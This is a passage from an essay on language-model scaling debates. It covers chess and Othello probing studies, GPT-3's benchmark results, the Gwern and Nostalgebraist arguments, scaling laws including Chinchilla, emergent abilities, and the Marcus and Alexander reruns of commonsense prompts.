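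Simple probes, which take a weighted sum of the network's internal values, had done badly on Othello-GPT. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that this was because the network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so "black" and "white" swap roles every turn. Simple probes worked very well when the researchers used them to detect "mine" and "yours" instead.

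In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Adam Karvonen (2024) repeated the experiment with real chess games, because random Othello games are an artificial test. His larger network had 50 million parameters and was trained one character at a time on 16 million games played online. About 99.8% of its moves were legal. A simple probe identified the contents of about 99% of squares. When Karvonen removed a piece from the network's internal board, the network became much more likely to choose moves that were legal without that piece.

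Karvonen also found that his network estimates the players' skill, as Alexander's commenter had suspected GPT-2 did. A program trained to predict moves predicts better if it can distinguish experts from beginners, so it can be capable of better chess than it plays. Karvonen isolated the part of the network's internal numbers that tracked skill and increased it. In games that began from scrambled positions, which look like the result of terrible play, this raised the network's win rate by up to 2.6 times.

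These experiments show that a network of this type can learn a board game well without having read English or any other text besides game records. They also make it unlikely that GPT-2 blundered against Alexander because it was too small. Presser's model had 30 times as many parameters as Karvonen's, but it trained for one day on about 2.4 million examples, using tokens designed for English prose. Karvonen's trained on 16 million games spelled out in single characters. Either difference could explain why Presser's model lost track of the board and Karvonen's did not. Supporters of scaling can fairly reply that more data is part of what they mean by scale.

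Othello-GPT and Karvonen's network are also counterexamples to a strong reading of Marcus's essay. He had doubted that prediction would produce an internal record of how things change over time. In these two cases it did, without any built-in component for tracking pieces. But a chessboard has 64 squares, fixed rules and a complete written list of every change, advantages that a story about someone leaving her keys in a pub lacks. Marcus's objection to drawing conclusions about common sense from games applies here too. Whether such an internal record amounts to understanding is a separate question, and also disputed.

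### General language models at the chessboard

Othello-GPT can only play Othello. In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model for following written instructions, and people soon discovered that it played chess about as well as a skilled human, without anyone having to fine-tune a separate copy for the game. This was the first kind of generality, one trained model with many skills, which Alexander's 2019 argument required.

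The French computer scientist Mathieu Acher had the model play hundreds of games against chess engines. In *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), he estimated its rating at around 1750 Elo, the level of a good club player. It attempted an illegal move in 16% of games, though the rate per move was much lower because a game has dozens of moves. The chat version of GPT-4, which was newer and more capable for most purposes, was much less reliable at chess.

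GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess skill probably didn't come from ordinary web text alone. OpenAI researchers disclosed later in 2023 that GPT-4's training data had included chess games, limited to players rated 1800 or higher. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct may have had similar training, though OpenAI has not confirmed it. If so, it learned chess much as Presser's GPT-2 did, except that the games were mixed with other text. That would still be an advance, because the same parameters would handle both chess and English.

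Progress since then has been uneven. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for eight general language models, which played without help from chess engines. A model that proposed an illegal move got three more attempts before it lost the game. In the first round, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 4–0. Kimi K2 followed standard openings for a few moves, as GPT-2 had in 2020, but then kept failing to find a legal move, and none of the four games lasted more than eight moves. The o3 model went on to win the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4.

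Sai Kolasani and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models in *LLM CHESS*, mostly against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Many models struggled to finish their games or to win consistently. Unlike Presser's GPT-2, they had to follow instructions over a long exchange to make each move, and some games ended because a model got the procedure wrong. Models that reason at length before answering did much better than the others.

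A 50-million-parameter network trained only on chess made legal moves more reliably than some general models many thousands of times larger, which makes it hard to argue that chess skill simply improves with size. These results are for models available in 2025, and later models may well do better.

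## The June 2020 argument that GPT-3 showed no falling returns to scale

Gwern and Presser had to retrain GPT-2 for each new kind of text, but GPT-3 could attempt many tasks without retraining. When OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on May 28, 2020, people who had followed GPT-2 closely disagreed about how much it mattered.

Alexander took up the disagreement two weeks later in *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released as audio on June 12. He presented it as a summary of questions raised by others, especially Gwern and Nostalgebraist. He broadly trusted both of them on AI and said he didn't know enough to decide between them, so the post would be "kind of incoherent". A reader commenting on Slate Star Codex the next day recalled that Alexander had mentioned doubts about whether such systems could be more inventive than people. Gwern made the fullest argument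 that returns to scale had not fallen.

### What OpenAI measured

Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with the seven smaller models they trained alongside it. As computing power increased, loss fell along almost the same curve OpenAI had already drawn from much smaller models. The effect of computing power on the models' abilities was far less consistent from task to task.

The most striking change was in arithmetic. The researchers asked each model questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", with zero, one or 50 solved examples in the input. The table gives GPT-3's scores.

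| Problem | No examples | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 27.4% | 29.2% |

The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time, even after 50 examples. It scored below 10% on every other kind of arithmetic problem.

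To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the three-digit test problems and found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes like forgetting to carry a 1. A summary in *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019* concludes from the search that the model was learning how to add. That is probably right for short sums, although the search covered only two ways of writing a sum and would have missed others, such as a table.

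GPT-3 did less well on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests designed to be hard for 2019 systems. The table compares GPT-3, which saw 32 examples of each task in its input, with two results from fine-tuned models.

| Test | GPT-3 | Fine-tuned BERT-Large | Best fine-tuned result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |
| Choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event (COPA) | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
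| Deciding whether one statement follows from another (RTE) | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| Deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

A coin toss would score 50 on the last three tests, so GPT-3 did no better than chance on WiC. GPT-3's average score was slightly higher than that of BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model with about one five-hundredth as many parameters. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was weak on several tasks that involve comparing two sentences. It also had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, and it could almost never identify a word spelled backwards.

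Performance improved steadily with model size when averaged across 42 tests scored by accuracy, but Brown and colleagues cautioned that this average was only a rough guide.

### Gwern's case for going further

Gwern commented on GPT-3 in his newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020) and set out his argument at length in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The results surprised him because other companies' large models had led him to think that the curves were starting to bend, and that by 100 billion parameters further scaling might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was well past that size, and its loss was still falling as the earlier curves predicted.

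He also believed that GPT-3 had a new kind of ability. GPT-2 had learned some common tasks, such as summarising, from its training text, but GPT-3 could work out an unfamiliar task from directions or examples in its input. Gwern called this meta-learning, or learning to learn. After trying the model himself that summer, he called it "qualitatively different" from GPT-2.

Gwern argues that a large network contains many smaller programs that compete to predict the text, some of which memorise. A list of memorised sums is easy to learn and short at first, so it wins early in training. But web text contains too many sums for any list to hold. The list has to keep growing as examples accumulate, and eventually the simplest program that predicts the sums is one that adds. Gwern thought that learning from examples emerged in the same way, because the training text contained so many slightly different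 tasks that a general method predicted it better than a separate method for each. GPT-2 was too small for this, or had not trained for long enough.

Researchers later found this kind of change in the tiny network that learned to add. In 2020, though, nobody had looked inside GPT-3 to check for it, so this part of the argument was a reasonable guess.

Gwern considered GPT-3 a poor example of what its method could achieve. Its basic design dated from 2018, it learned only from text, and its training data would fit on a laptop. Its tokens represented numbers badly, and he thought OpenAI's prompts had lowered its scores. He argued that if a model with so many faults could improve this much, better ones should do more. He estimated that GPT-3 cost around $5 million to train and thought that models with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million, which governments and large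 companies could easily afford. Judging by eye from the published graphs, he expected models to solve many tests by 10 trillion parameters, including WinoGrande, a larger and harder relative of the Winograd Schema Challenge.

This is a strong case for the weak form of the scaling hypothesis. It gives less support to the strong form, which Gwern also favoured, because we can't tell from a model's predicted loss what it will be able to do. He himself asked how anyone could predict which abilities would emerge and when, and he had no answer.

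### Nostalgebraist's disappointment

Nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, agreed that GPT-3 was a bigger GPT-2 and thought this was the problem with it. GPT-2 had mattered because people did not yet know how much making a model larger could improve it. Other groups had since built similar models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, so Nostalgebraist did not consider another increase in size a fundamental advance.

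Some readers replied that a successful prediction is worth something. One wrote that the GPT-2 paper had predicted that larger models would be more general, and that the GPT-3 paper had confirmed it. Another, who had believed in scaling but not quite "deep down", went from 60% to 90% confident that language models could be scaled up. The same reader's estimate of the chance that some form of transformative AI was less than five years away rose only from about 20% to 30%. The smaller second change seems sensible, because GPT-3 was a much stronger test of whether the trend would continue than of where it would end.

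Nostalgebraist's more serious complaint was about the test scores. He had found GPT-2's scores charming because nobody had trained it for the tests, and he compared it to an artist showing off by painting with the wrong hand. The GPT-3 paper treated such scores as its main result, but they were often no better than a fine-tuned BERT's, even though GPT-3 was a hundred times larger than GPT-2.

Nostalgebraist also doubted that GPT-3 learned much from its examples. A system that learns as it goes should keep improving as it sees more examples. On one graph of SuperGLUE scores, GPT-3 improved with the first example, but Nostalgebraist read the line after that as almost flat.

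Nostalgebraist found the arithmetic results puzzling. If GPT-3 had learned ordinary addition from web text, it shouldn't need examples to learn what a plus sign means. If it needed them because it could reason about any system of rules, even one that gave the plus sign another meaning, that would be an astonishing ability, and OpenAI would surely have mentioned it. Perhaps the examples only showed GPT-3 that the task was arithmetic, but then it was unclear what a fiftieth example could add to the first forty-nine.

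OpenAI's scores partly resolve this. With one example, GPT-3 scored 99.6% on two-digit addition, and another 49 made little difference. On three-digit addition, the extra 49 raised its score by about 15 points, so GPT-3 did get something from them, perhaps a stronger signal that only an exact answer would do. A better experiment would change the rules so that a model could succeed only by learning from the examples. Jerry Wei and colleagues did this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), for instance by labelling positive sentences as negative in every example. Small models mostly ignored the reversed labels, while large ones tended to follow them. This supports Gwern's view that learning from examples improves with size.

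Nostalgebraist was more impressed by a test that Brown and colleagues had barely discussed. The researchers gave GPT-3 an invented word, such as "farduddle", meaning to jump up and down very fast, and asked for a sentence using it. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". It succeeded in all six attempts the paper reported. The task is closely related to the wug test, and earlier language programs had struggled with it. Nostalgebraist couldn't understand why OpenAI had measured some 40 other tasks in detail but tried this one only six times.

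In a later review, Nostalgebraist stood by most of the post but withdrew the remark that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting paper of its kind one could imagine in 2020, because a much larger model is worth studying even if it turns out to be nothing special. Nostalgebraist had also assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting for practical work, since spending a few days preparing training data usually gave better results, and was completely surprised when OpenAI decided to sell access to GPT-3 as a system that people would control through prompts.

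Gwern and Nostalgebraist agreed more than Alexander's description suggests. Both thought the standard tests missed what was interesting about GPT-3. Gwern wrote that nothing in its scores on tests like LAMBADA suggested it could write the jokes and stories it did, and he urged people to read the samples. Nostalgebraist also judged models by reading their output, but had spent a year with GPT-2 and already seen it use words subtly and pick up hints in a prompt. When GPT-3 showed similar talents, Nostalgebraist thought the tests were finally detecting something GPT-2 could already do.

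### How one curve can show both steady and falling returns

Neither of them disputed the loss curve. Nostalgebraist, in the comments on *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, called it remarkably smooth and agreed that it continued to 175 billion parameters. The curve came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many models of different sizes. They found that loss follows a power law:

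loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is computing power, a is a constant and b sets how quickly loss falls. Loss follows similar laws as model size or the amount of text grows, as long as the other ingredients aren't in short supply. Some of these trends held while the quantity being increased grew more than ten-million-fold. Changing the network's shape, such as by making it deeper and narrower, had little effect on loss.

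For computing power, b is roughly 0.05. Since 100^(−0.05) is about 0.79, a hundredfold increase in computing power cuts loss by about 20%. The table shows this for a hypothetical model with a starting loss of 4. As with Gwern's poetry model, the loss can be converted into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token.

| Computing power | Loss | Fall since the previous row | Typical probability of the correct token |
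|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | | 2% |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 13% |

Returns in this table are steady in percentage terms, since every hundredfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by a fifth. They fall when measured in points of loss, and fall very steeply when measured in points per unit of computing power. The first 99 extra units reduce the loss by 0.8, while the last 990,000 reduce it by only 0.5. When measured by the probability of the correct token, the gains get larger with every row.

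Gwern's *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* says that "diminishing returns" really means results worse than the known power laws predict. GPT-3 showed no diminishing returns in that sense. An economist would use the phrase for a shrinking gain from each extra dollar, and in that sense language models had shown diminishing returns all along. Gwern's definition is the right one for checking whether a trend has broken. But a company can't use it to decide whether the next increase in scale is worth the price, because that depends on what a model with lower loss can do.

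The power law also can't continue forever. It eventually predicts a loss close to zero, but no model can reliably predict the result of a coin toss in a news story. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve must flatten before that point, though they had seen no sign of it yet.

### From lower loss to new abilities

In the comments, Nostalgebraist argued that learning from examples did not improve as smoothly as loss did. The average score rose slowly with model size, but larger models hardly improved on some tasks, such as WiC, and only the largest had begun to succeed on others, such as arithmetic. A commenter called these successes "phase changes" and thought they counted in GPT-3's favour, since it was solving problems that every smaller model had failed to solve. The commenter also complained that Nostalgebraist had made no predictions that GPT-3 could have refuted. Nostalgebraist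 answered that past trends would have suggested better scores on all tasks, with fine-tuned models still well ahead on most of them, and that GPT-3's results were much like that.

The flat line on WiC turned out to be poor evidence of a limit. Another commenter pointed out that someone had already closed half the gap just by writing better prompts for GPT-3. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance on the test. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 struggled with such comparisons because it reads left to right, but PaLM does too.

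Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples, including GPT-3's arithmetic. If new abilities really appear without warning, optimists in 2020 couldn't say what the next model would do, and sceptics couldn't infer much from what the current one failed to do.

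Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo challenged this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that many of the jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit right improves steadily, but it scores a point only if all four digits of an answer are right. If the digits are independent, its score is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the fourth power.

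| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all four right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 65% | 18% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 95% | 81% |

The left-hand column rises by 15 points each time, while the right-hand column rises by 12, then 23, then 40. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave models from the GPT-3 family partial credit for nearly correct sums, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also tested the smaller models on many more questions and found that these models had low but better-than-chance accuracy. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, one of which gives credit only for exact matches.

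This explains much of the pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic, but the jump still matters, because a person who needs to add two numbers can't use a sum with only three of its four digits correct. The finding matters more for forecasting, because partial credit can show that an ability is developing. This may not always work, since Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even with smoother measures.

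People tried to forecast abilities from GPT-3's results soon after they came out. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a post that plots test scores against loss, extends most of them with straight lines and S-shaped curves. The post leaves arithmetic, word scrambling and ANLI, a test of logical inference, out of its individual straight-line forecasts because their scores clearly didn't follow a straight line. It also warns that when scores are noisy, no one can tell where an S-shaped curve will turn upwards until well after it has done so.

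Nostalgebraist made a bolder forecast in November 2021. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger expected people to make wonderful things with bigger models, but said the models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, and little would come of it. Later models that reason at length before answering make this forecast hard to defend. But companies trained those models with more than next-word prediction, so their success is only partly a result of scale.

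### More text instead of more parameters

Gwern expected the next models to have trillions of parameters. He had good reason to, because Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that a laboratory with ten times as much computing power should make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this balance was wrong in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the computing power, each should be about 3.2 times as large. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for adjusting parameters in short training runs as in long ones, which made the short runs' results worse than they could have been.

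To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind had used about the same computing power to train Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, and it also beat GPT-3, which was two and a half times its size. By the same rule, a model as large as GPT-3 should have been trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, but GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion.

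Their formula for loss separates the causes:

loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large both become, which corrects the old formula, where the loss could fall towards zero, an impossible result. With the published values of A and B, GPT-3's shortage of text added about 0.25 to its loss, and its limited size added only about 0.06. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found errors in how Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted these values. With the corrected values, the shortage of text added about 0.13, still roughly twice the effect of size.

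Gwern was therefore right that GPT-3 was far from the limit, but a lack of parameters was the smaller part of what held it back. The correction is also a reason not to measure progress by parameter count. Ege Erdil writes in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the largest models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, but that the trend reversed in 2023, and the leading models when he wrote were about a tenth of GPT-4's size. Models kept improving even though scaling, if defined as adding parameters, had gone backwards.

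In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed earlier results and found that scores on particular tasks followed a simple predictable trend only 39% of the time. Small changes to an experiment, such as using a different body of text to measure loss, could alter the trend completely. Loss remained far more predictable than the abilities people wanted to forecast from it, as Nostalgebraist had said in 2020.

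*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, gives a reason to keep paying for small gains. If a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point on single steps would therefore let the model complete tasks ten times as long. In their experiments, larger models did carry out many more steps correctly, but the errors weren't independent. A model that had made mistakes earlier in a task was more likely to make another, much as Gwern's imitation of Pope got worse after each bad line. Making models larger did not fix this, but training them to reason before they answered largely did.

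## The June 2022 rerun of Marcus's questions on GPT-3

By early 2022 Marcus thought the gains from larger models were already running out. He made the case that March in a Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is the method that produced GPT-3. In June he and Alexander argued about a more easily checked question, whether a newer GPT-3 could answer the questions Marcus had used against GPT-2 and the original GPT-3.

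### What Marcus said had stalled

Marcus argued that the smooth curves found by Kaplan and colleagues measured how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. He did not claim that language models had stopped improving, but he pointed out that scaling laws are only observed trends, like Moore's law, the steady progress in computer chips that held for decades and then arguably began to slow.

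Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall was narrower than his title suggested. He wrote that in models larger than GPT-3, scaling "starts to falter on some measures, such as toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning, and common sense," and that deep learning was "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns.

He cited two papers for this. In one, DeepMind researchers reported that increasing the size of Gopher helped most with reading comprehension and fact-checking and less with logic and mathematics. In the other, Google researchers found that increasing the size of the chatbot LaMDA improved the quality of conversation, with smaller gains in safety and factual accuracy. Marcus summarised the LaMDA result as more fluency but no more trustworthiness. That is a little too strong, since both teams found slower improvement rather than none. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM,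 he said the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence. This contradicts the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, but slow progress on a few measures is only modest evidence for his claim.

Marcus again proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation. He argued that much human knowledge already exists in symbols, and that symbolic programs do arithmetic and multi-step reasoning more reliably and are easier to inspect. His newest example was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one. NetHack supports his argument better than Go does because it builds a new dungeon each time, so players can't memorise the map. But it is still a game with fixed rules, and the winner was not a hybrid.

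### The August 2020 tests of GPT-3

Marcus had already tested GPT-3 with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. OpenAI didn't give them access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts for them. In their August 2020 *MIT Technology Review* article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, they complained that the lack of access had forced them to use a small sample and might have hidden worse problems.

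Marcus and Davis published every result in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. The 157 tests used about 80 different prompts, nearly all of which were run at two settings. At one setting GPT-3 always chose the most probable next token, and at the other it chose partly at random. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

They also warned readers that these totals were "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that used a version of GPT-3, and thrown out the ones it handled well without recording how many. GPT-3's failure rate on everyday questions of this kind was therefore probably lower than 45%, but how much lower is unknown.

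Some of the failures were obvious. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, and GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. Other failures depended on strict marking. GPT-3 had a diner with no spoon for his soup ask to share his neighbour's, which Marcus and Davis marked as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant.

### Alexander's two reruns

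In *My Bet*, Alexander explained why he expected image-generating programs to stop making silly mistakes, using the language models as evidence. He thought critics and AI companies were repeating a cycle in which Marcus listed things a model couldn't do, a bigger model did them, and Marcus made a new list.

To test this, he gave a 2022 version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed.

| Prompt in brief | Continuation by the 2022 GPT-3 | Alexander's mark |
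|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, plus another | Three | Right |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | Four | Right |
| Keys left in a pub before going home | In the speaker's purse | Wrong |
| All the water comes out of a broken bottle | A third of a litre is left | Wrong |
| Drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle | Death | Right |
| Dropping an anvil on a foot | The foot bleeds | Unsure |
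| Growing up in Mykonos | Fluent Greek | Right |
| Growing up in Trenton | Fluent Spanish | Unsure |
| Growing up in Hamburg | Fluent German | Right |

He counted five to seven correct answers, depending on how strictly they are graded. The mark for the Hamburg answer is slightly generous, because the speaker then says she isn't a native speaker of German. The nine prompts also left out Marcus's logic puzzles, such as the one about Peter and Susan in Springfield.

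Alexander thought the prompts caused some of the remaining errors. When he asked what the first language of someone from Trenton most likely was, GPT-3 answered English. He also reworded the prompt about the keys twice. GPT-3 continued the first version by saying that the keys would be gone by morning, which is plausible. It gave the right answer to the second, which he wrote as a question with a space for the answer. It is fair to ask a clearer question, but rewording only the failed prompts tends to raise the score.

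He then took six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) soon ran the same six on text-davinci-002, the public 2022 version, so the two sets of results can be compared.

| Prompt in brief | Original GPT-3 | Alexander's 2022 run | Davis and Marcus's 2022 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies | Takes a sip to check the taste (right) | Won't taste great but is probably fine (flawed) |
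| Table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Remove the table's legs (right) | Turn the table sideways (right) |
| Lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | Wears the bathing suit to court | Wears it and prepares an excuse (half right) | Wears it and prepares an excuse (wrong) |
| Jack already has a top, so don't buy him one | "He will get a top" | "He will like a bottom" (wrong) | "He will make you buy him a top" (wrong) |
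| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's (right) | At the dry cleaner's (right) |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Founds a cremation association | Ash makes it bitter (right) | Ash gets into it (right) |

Alexander gave GPT-3 4.5 out of 6. Davis and Marcus counted three successes, one flawed answer and two failures. Most of the gap comes from how they marked the answers, because the two bathing-suit answers were nearly identical for their first 15 words. Davis and Marcus marked theirs down partly because it included the idea that a court might allow swimwear in hot weather.

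### Rerunning only the failures

Davis and Marcus objected mainly that Alexander had retested only prompts the old model got wrong. He could find improvements that way, but not anything that had got worse.

Retesting a model only on questions it failed also makes it look better when it hasn't changed. Suppose a program has a random 50% chance of answering any question correctly. If someone collects six questions it got wrong and asks them again, it should get about three right. The fair comparison for Alexander's 4.5 is therefore some number well above zero.

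In the 2020 records, the original GPT-3's answer at one setting was to saw the door in half, but at the other it was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. Its answer about the cigarette was also acceptable at one of the two settings. So the original model had already passed at least two of the six prompts that Alexander's readers would think it couldn't pass.

Davis and Marcus reran the whole set to get a fairer comparison.

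| Version of GPT-3 | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| June 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

A difference of five percentage points on 80 prompts is only four questions, so it could easily be chance. The new version also got some old questions wrong. In one, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. The 2020 GPT-3 had correctly answered seven, but the 2022 version answered five. It also failed a prompt about a photograph that supposedly shows both Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. A careful reader would conclude that the photograph was fake, but GPT-3 answered that it was taken no earlier than 1928.

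These totals probably understate GPT-3's progress. Davis and Marcus themselves found that the new version wandered off the subject less, gave fewer ridiculous answers and made subtler errors. On their strict scale, a small slip got the same mark as total nonsense. In one story, a woman adopts a dog from a friend whose family member Katie is allergic to it. GPT-3 handled the adoption well and then added that the dog and Katie had been best friends ever since. That reasonably counts as a failure, but it is a much less serious error than the cremation association.

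The full rerun is better evidence of how much GPT-3 improved between 2020 and 2022 than Alexander's six prompts are, but it does less to weaken his claim about GPT-2. On the earlier LessWrong post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a user reported that GPT-3 had handled all the GPT-2 examples tried so far, after a prompt in which Stephen Hawking answers questions clearly and correctly. The better prompt clearly helped, but the hundredfold increase in size probably did too.

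### A model trained to follow instructions

Alexander called the 2022 model a "shiny new bigger version of GPT-3", and in his post's title he credited size with fixing flubs. But OpenAI had also changed how it trained the model. It had hired people to write good responses to instructions and to rank the model's own responses, then used their work for further training. OpenAI's 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the resulting models, called InstructGPT. The largest was the same size as the original GPT-3.

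In that paper, Long Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3. This shows that training on instructions could greatly improve a model's answers without making it larger, though the answers people prefer don't necessarily show more common sense.

Its effects appear in Davis and Marcus's transcripts. Given a story in which a character stirs her coffee with a pen, the original GPT-3 only continued the story, while the 2022 version finished it and then advised the reader to use a fork or a chopstick. A model that treats a prompt as a request for help is more likely to say where the dry cleaning is, even if it has no more information about dry cleaners than before.

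In *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data* (2022), Collier, Liu and Shareghi used a more controlled test to compare answers from versions of GPT-3 with people's answers. GPT-3 did about as well as people on several relations, such as synonyms and opposites, but was worse at ordering things by size or intensity. Versions not trained on human judgments also scored near the bottom of the human range on questions about an object's parts and contents. This fits the view that further training, without a larger model, can narrow some apparent gaps in common sense more easily than others.

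Alexander's reruns therefore support the claim that AI companies will fix many known flubs within a year or two, but they don't show that the improvement came from size. This matters for the scaling hypothesis, because training on people's ratings is separate from scaling, but it hardly matters for a forecast about products, since companies can use both.

### Did OpenAI train on Marcus's questions?

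In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus replied to Alexander that OpenAI might have added his examples to its training data. Marcus had published the GPT-2 prompts in January 2020 and the full GPT-3 set that August, and OpenAI kept its training data secret. This contamination objection would apply even if OpenAI hadn't cheated, because an ordinary copy of the web would include both pages.

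Alexander had anticipated this. He said he had tested a similar example of his own for each of the GPT-2 prompts and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's by hand. The check was sensible, but he didn't print his examples or their answers, so readers can't judge how close the examples were to Marcus's.

The full rerun provides some evidence against heavy contamination. If the 2022 model had memorised good answers to the published set, it should have scored much better than 50%, and it shouldn't have got the frog question wrong. Marcus and Davis's page would also have been a confusing source, because it gives GPT-3's own continuation after each prompt, and many of those are wrong. Contamination could still have improved the model's answers to a few of the best-known examples, since people discussed them widely.

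### Fixed examples and unfixed faults

Marcus treated contamination as a side issue. He mainly replied that OpenAI had fixed some of his examples without solving any of the general problems behind them, such as physical, social and biological reasoning or keeping track of objects. In his view, newer models only had richer statistics about words.

His new example used a recently famous prompt, "Let's think step by step", which researchers had found improved GPT-3's scores on some reasoning tests. Davis added the phrase to a question about when Sally's cow, which had died the day before, would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that burying the cow takes a few hours and producing a new one takes nine months, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

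Davis collected more failures in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*. He described the collection as "somewhat cherry-picked" but said it represented most of what he had tried, apart from about ten correct answers to one story and some Winograd schemas. As with Marcus's GPT-2 examples, readers can't work out a failure rate from this collection. A critic who tries 150 prompts will find about three errors even if the model is right 98% of the time.

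Alexander had already conceded part of Marcus's argument, that fixing a flub doesn't prove a model understands. His example was ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. If its programmers stopped it from restarting the conversation whenever someone said hello, a critic could still say correctly that it had nothing like human intelligence. But Alexander objected that the flubs didn't prove a lack of understanding either, because each one Marcus offered disappeared in the next model.

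This is fair to Marcus's examples but less fair to his theory, which is about a kind of failure. A model that lacks a reliable record of who has what should get some questions about frogs right and others wrong, and which ones it gets wrong should change from version to version. That is roughly what Davis and Marcus found. But neither man had said in advance how rare the failures would have to become before they stopped supporting the theory.

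In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples...*, Pinker raised a different objection. He admitted that his intuitions about what large networks could do had been wrong, and allowed that Alexander might be right about the blunders. But he thought that people use language mainly to express and recognise intentions, whereas GPT-3 was trained to extend a text. On this view, a model that stopped making the mistakes Marcus had found would not necessarily be any closer to having intentions to express.

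### The bet on GPT-4 that Alexander declined

Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model had basically the same design as GPT-3 with more data.

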